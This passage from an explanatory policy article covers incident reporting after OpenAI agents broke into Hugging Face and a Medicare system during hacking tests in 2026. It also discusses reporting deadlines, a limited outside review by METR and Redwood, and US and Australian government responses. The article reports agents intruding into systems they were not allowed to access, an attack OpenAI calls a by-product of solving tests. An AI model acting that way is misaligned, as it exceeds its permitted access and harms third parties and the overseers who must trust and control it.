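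Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, similarly said that the time between someone finding a software flaw and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours.

OpenAI's new 30-minute goal is closer to what software needs for detection and the first response. Such a short limit will cause false alarms, but pausing a test uses up only some time and computing power. A one-day limit for telling the victim is still reasonable, because people have to work out whose systems an agent has entered and find someone there who can help. OpenAI managed this in July once it began investigating the right alert.

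### Whether any law required a report

European law probably required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, as Bastians and Herbosch argue, and the company did notify the European Commission. California's rule on loss of control probably did not apply, because it covers only incidents involving death or bodily injury. Under both laws, companies report to public authorities, so neither law would have ensured that Hugging Face learned who had attacked it.

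Australia had no such law. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that companies could decide whether to disclose these incidents. HeadTopics reports that the agent's access broke no current law, and that the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. Suppose Australia had given companies 72 hours from discovery, as New York will from 2027. If OpenAI discovered the break-in on 12 August, it would have had to report by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. But that would still have been 57 days after the agent entered the site. To shorten the rest, a law would have to require companies to monitor their agents or search their records regularly, because a company that never looked would have nothing to report.

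### OpenAI's explanation and the outside review

OpenAI says its models' attack on Hugging Face was an unintended by-product of trying to solve the hacking tests, and that a research prototype it never meant to release carried out most of the attack. It says, similarly, that the agent in the Medicare incident was looking for answers to questions about Australia. Neither explanation accounts for why the company took at least 29 days to write an email. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI admitted that its first responses "fell short", as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised.

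OpenAI also let outsiders examine the July attack, showing more openness than most victims of a computer attack could expect from the company responsible. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the researchers' conclusions except where the text notes it.

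However, OpenAI asked the researchers to review only events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). All three earlier warnings came before that period, and OpenAI's role was discovered after it. The public therefore depends mainly on OpenAI's own account for what its staff knew and why they did not stop the tests.

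METR wants future investigators to be able to interview staff, read complete records, run the models themselves and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It suggests a narrower first investigation could establish the basic facts quickly. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, on the forum LessWrong, wanted investigators to have the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have, and a law requiring it after severe incidents if companies would not agree. Investigators would then choose which weeks to examine, which would solve the problem of the remit.

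### What governments did

The American government mostly relied on voluntary arrangements. On 25 September it announced regular talks with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments planned their next exchange by November. The channel gives each government someone to contact, but the two also need to agree on which incidents to report. The channel would not have helped Australia, which was waiting to hear from an American company.

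Four days later President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor might discover an incident that a company had kept quiet, but nobody can enforce the accord in court.

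The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection law, has powers that the accord lacks. *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (Reuters, 2026) reports that an official confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot have been the original reason for it.

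Australia went further towards a legal duty to report. A parliamentary committee on AI, set up in August, wrote to Albanese on 12 October to recommend placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report incidents and safety findings. Kwon had told the committee that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

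On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review by its own agencies and promised a new AI safety regulator. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) describes breach reporting as one of the mandatory safeguards. But the recommendation is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review sets no reporting rule or start date. The government did not publish the findings, so outsiders cannot see what the review concluded about the agencies' own delays.

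The committee had published its final report, with 46 recommendations, by early December. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises the proposals, which include clear reporting deadlines and evaluators with "employee-like access" to AI companies. Under the proposals, regulators could not use certain information from a company's compulsory incident reports to penalise it, but they could still investigate independently and penalise it based on what they found.

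This is a sensible compromise. A company would have less to fear from reporting promptly, but it could not escape all punishment just by doing so. The protection would not stop customers from leaving or victims from suing, so some companies might still choose not to report. The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027, and the committee's recommendations do not change the law in the meantime.
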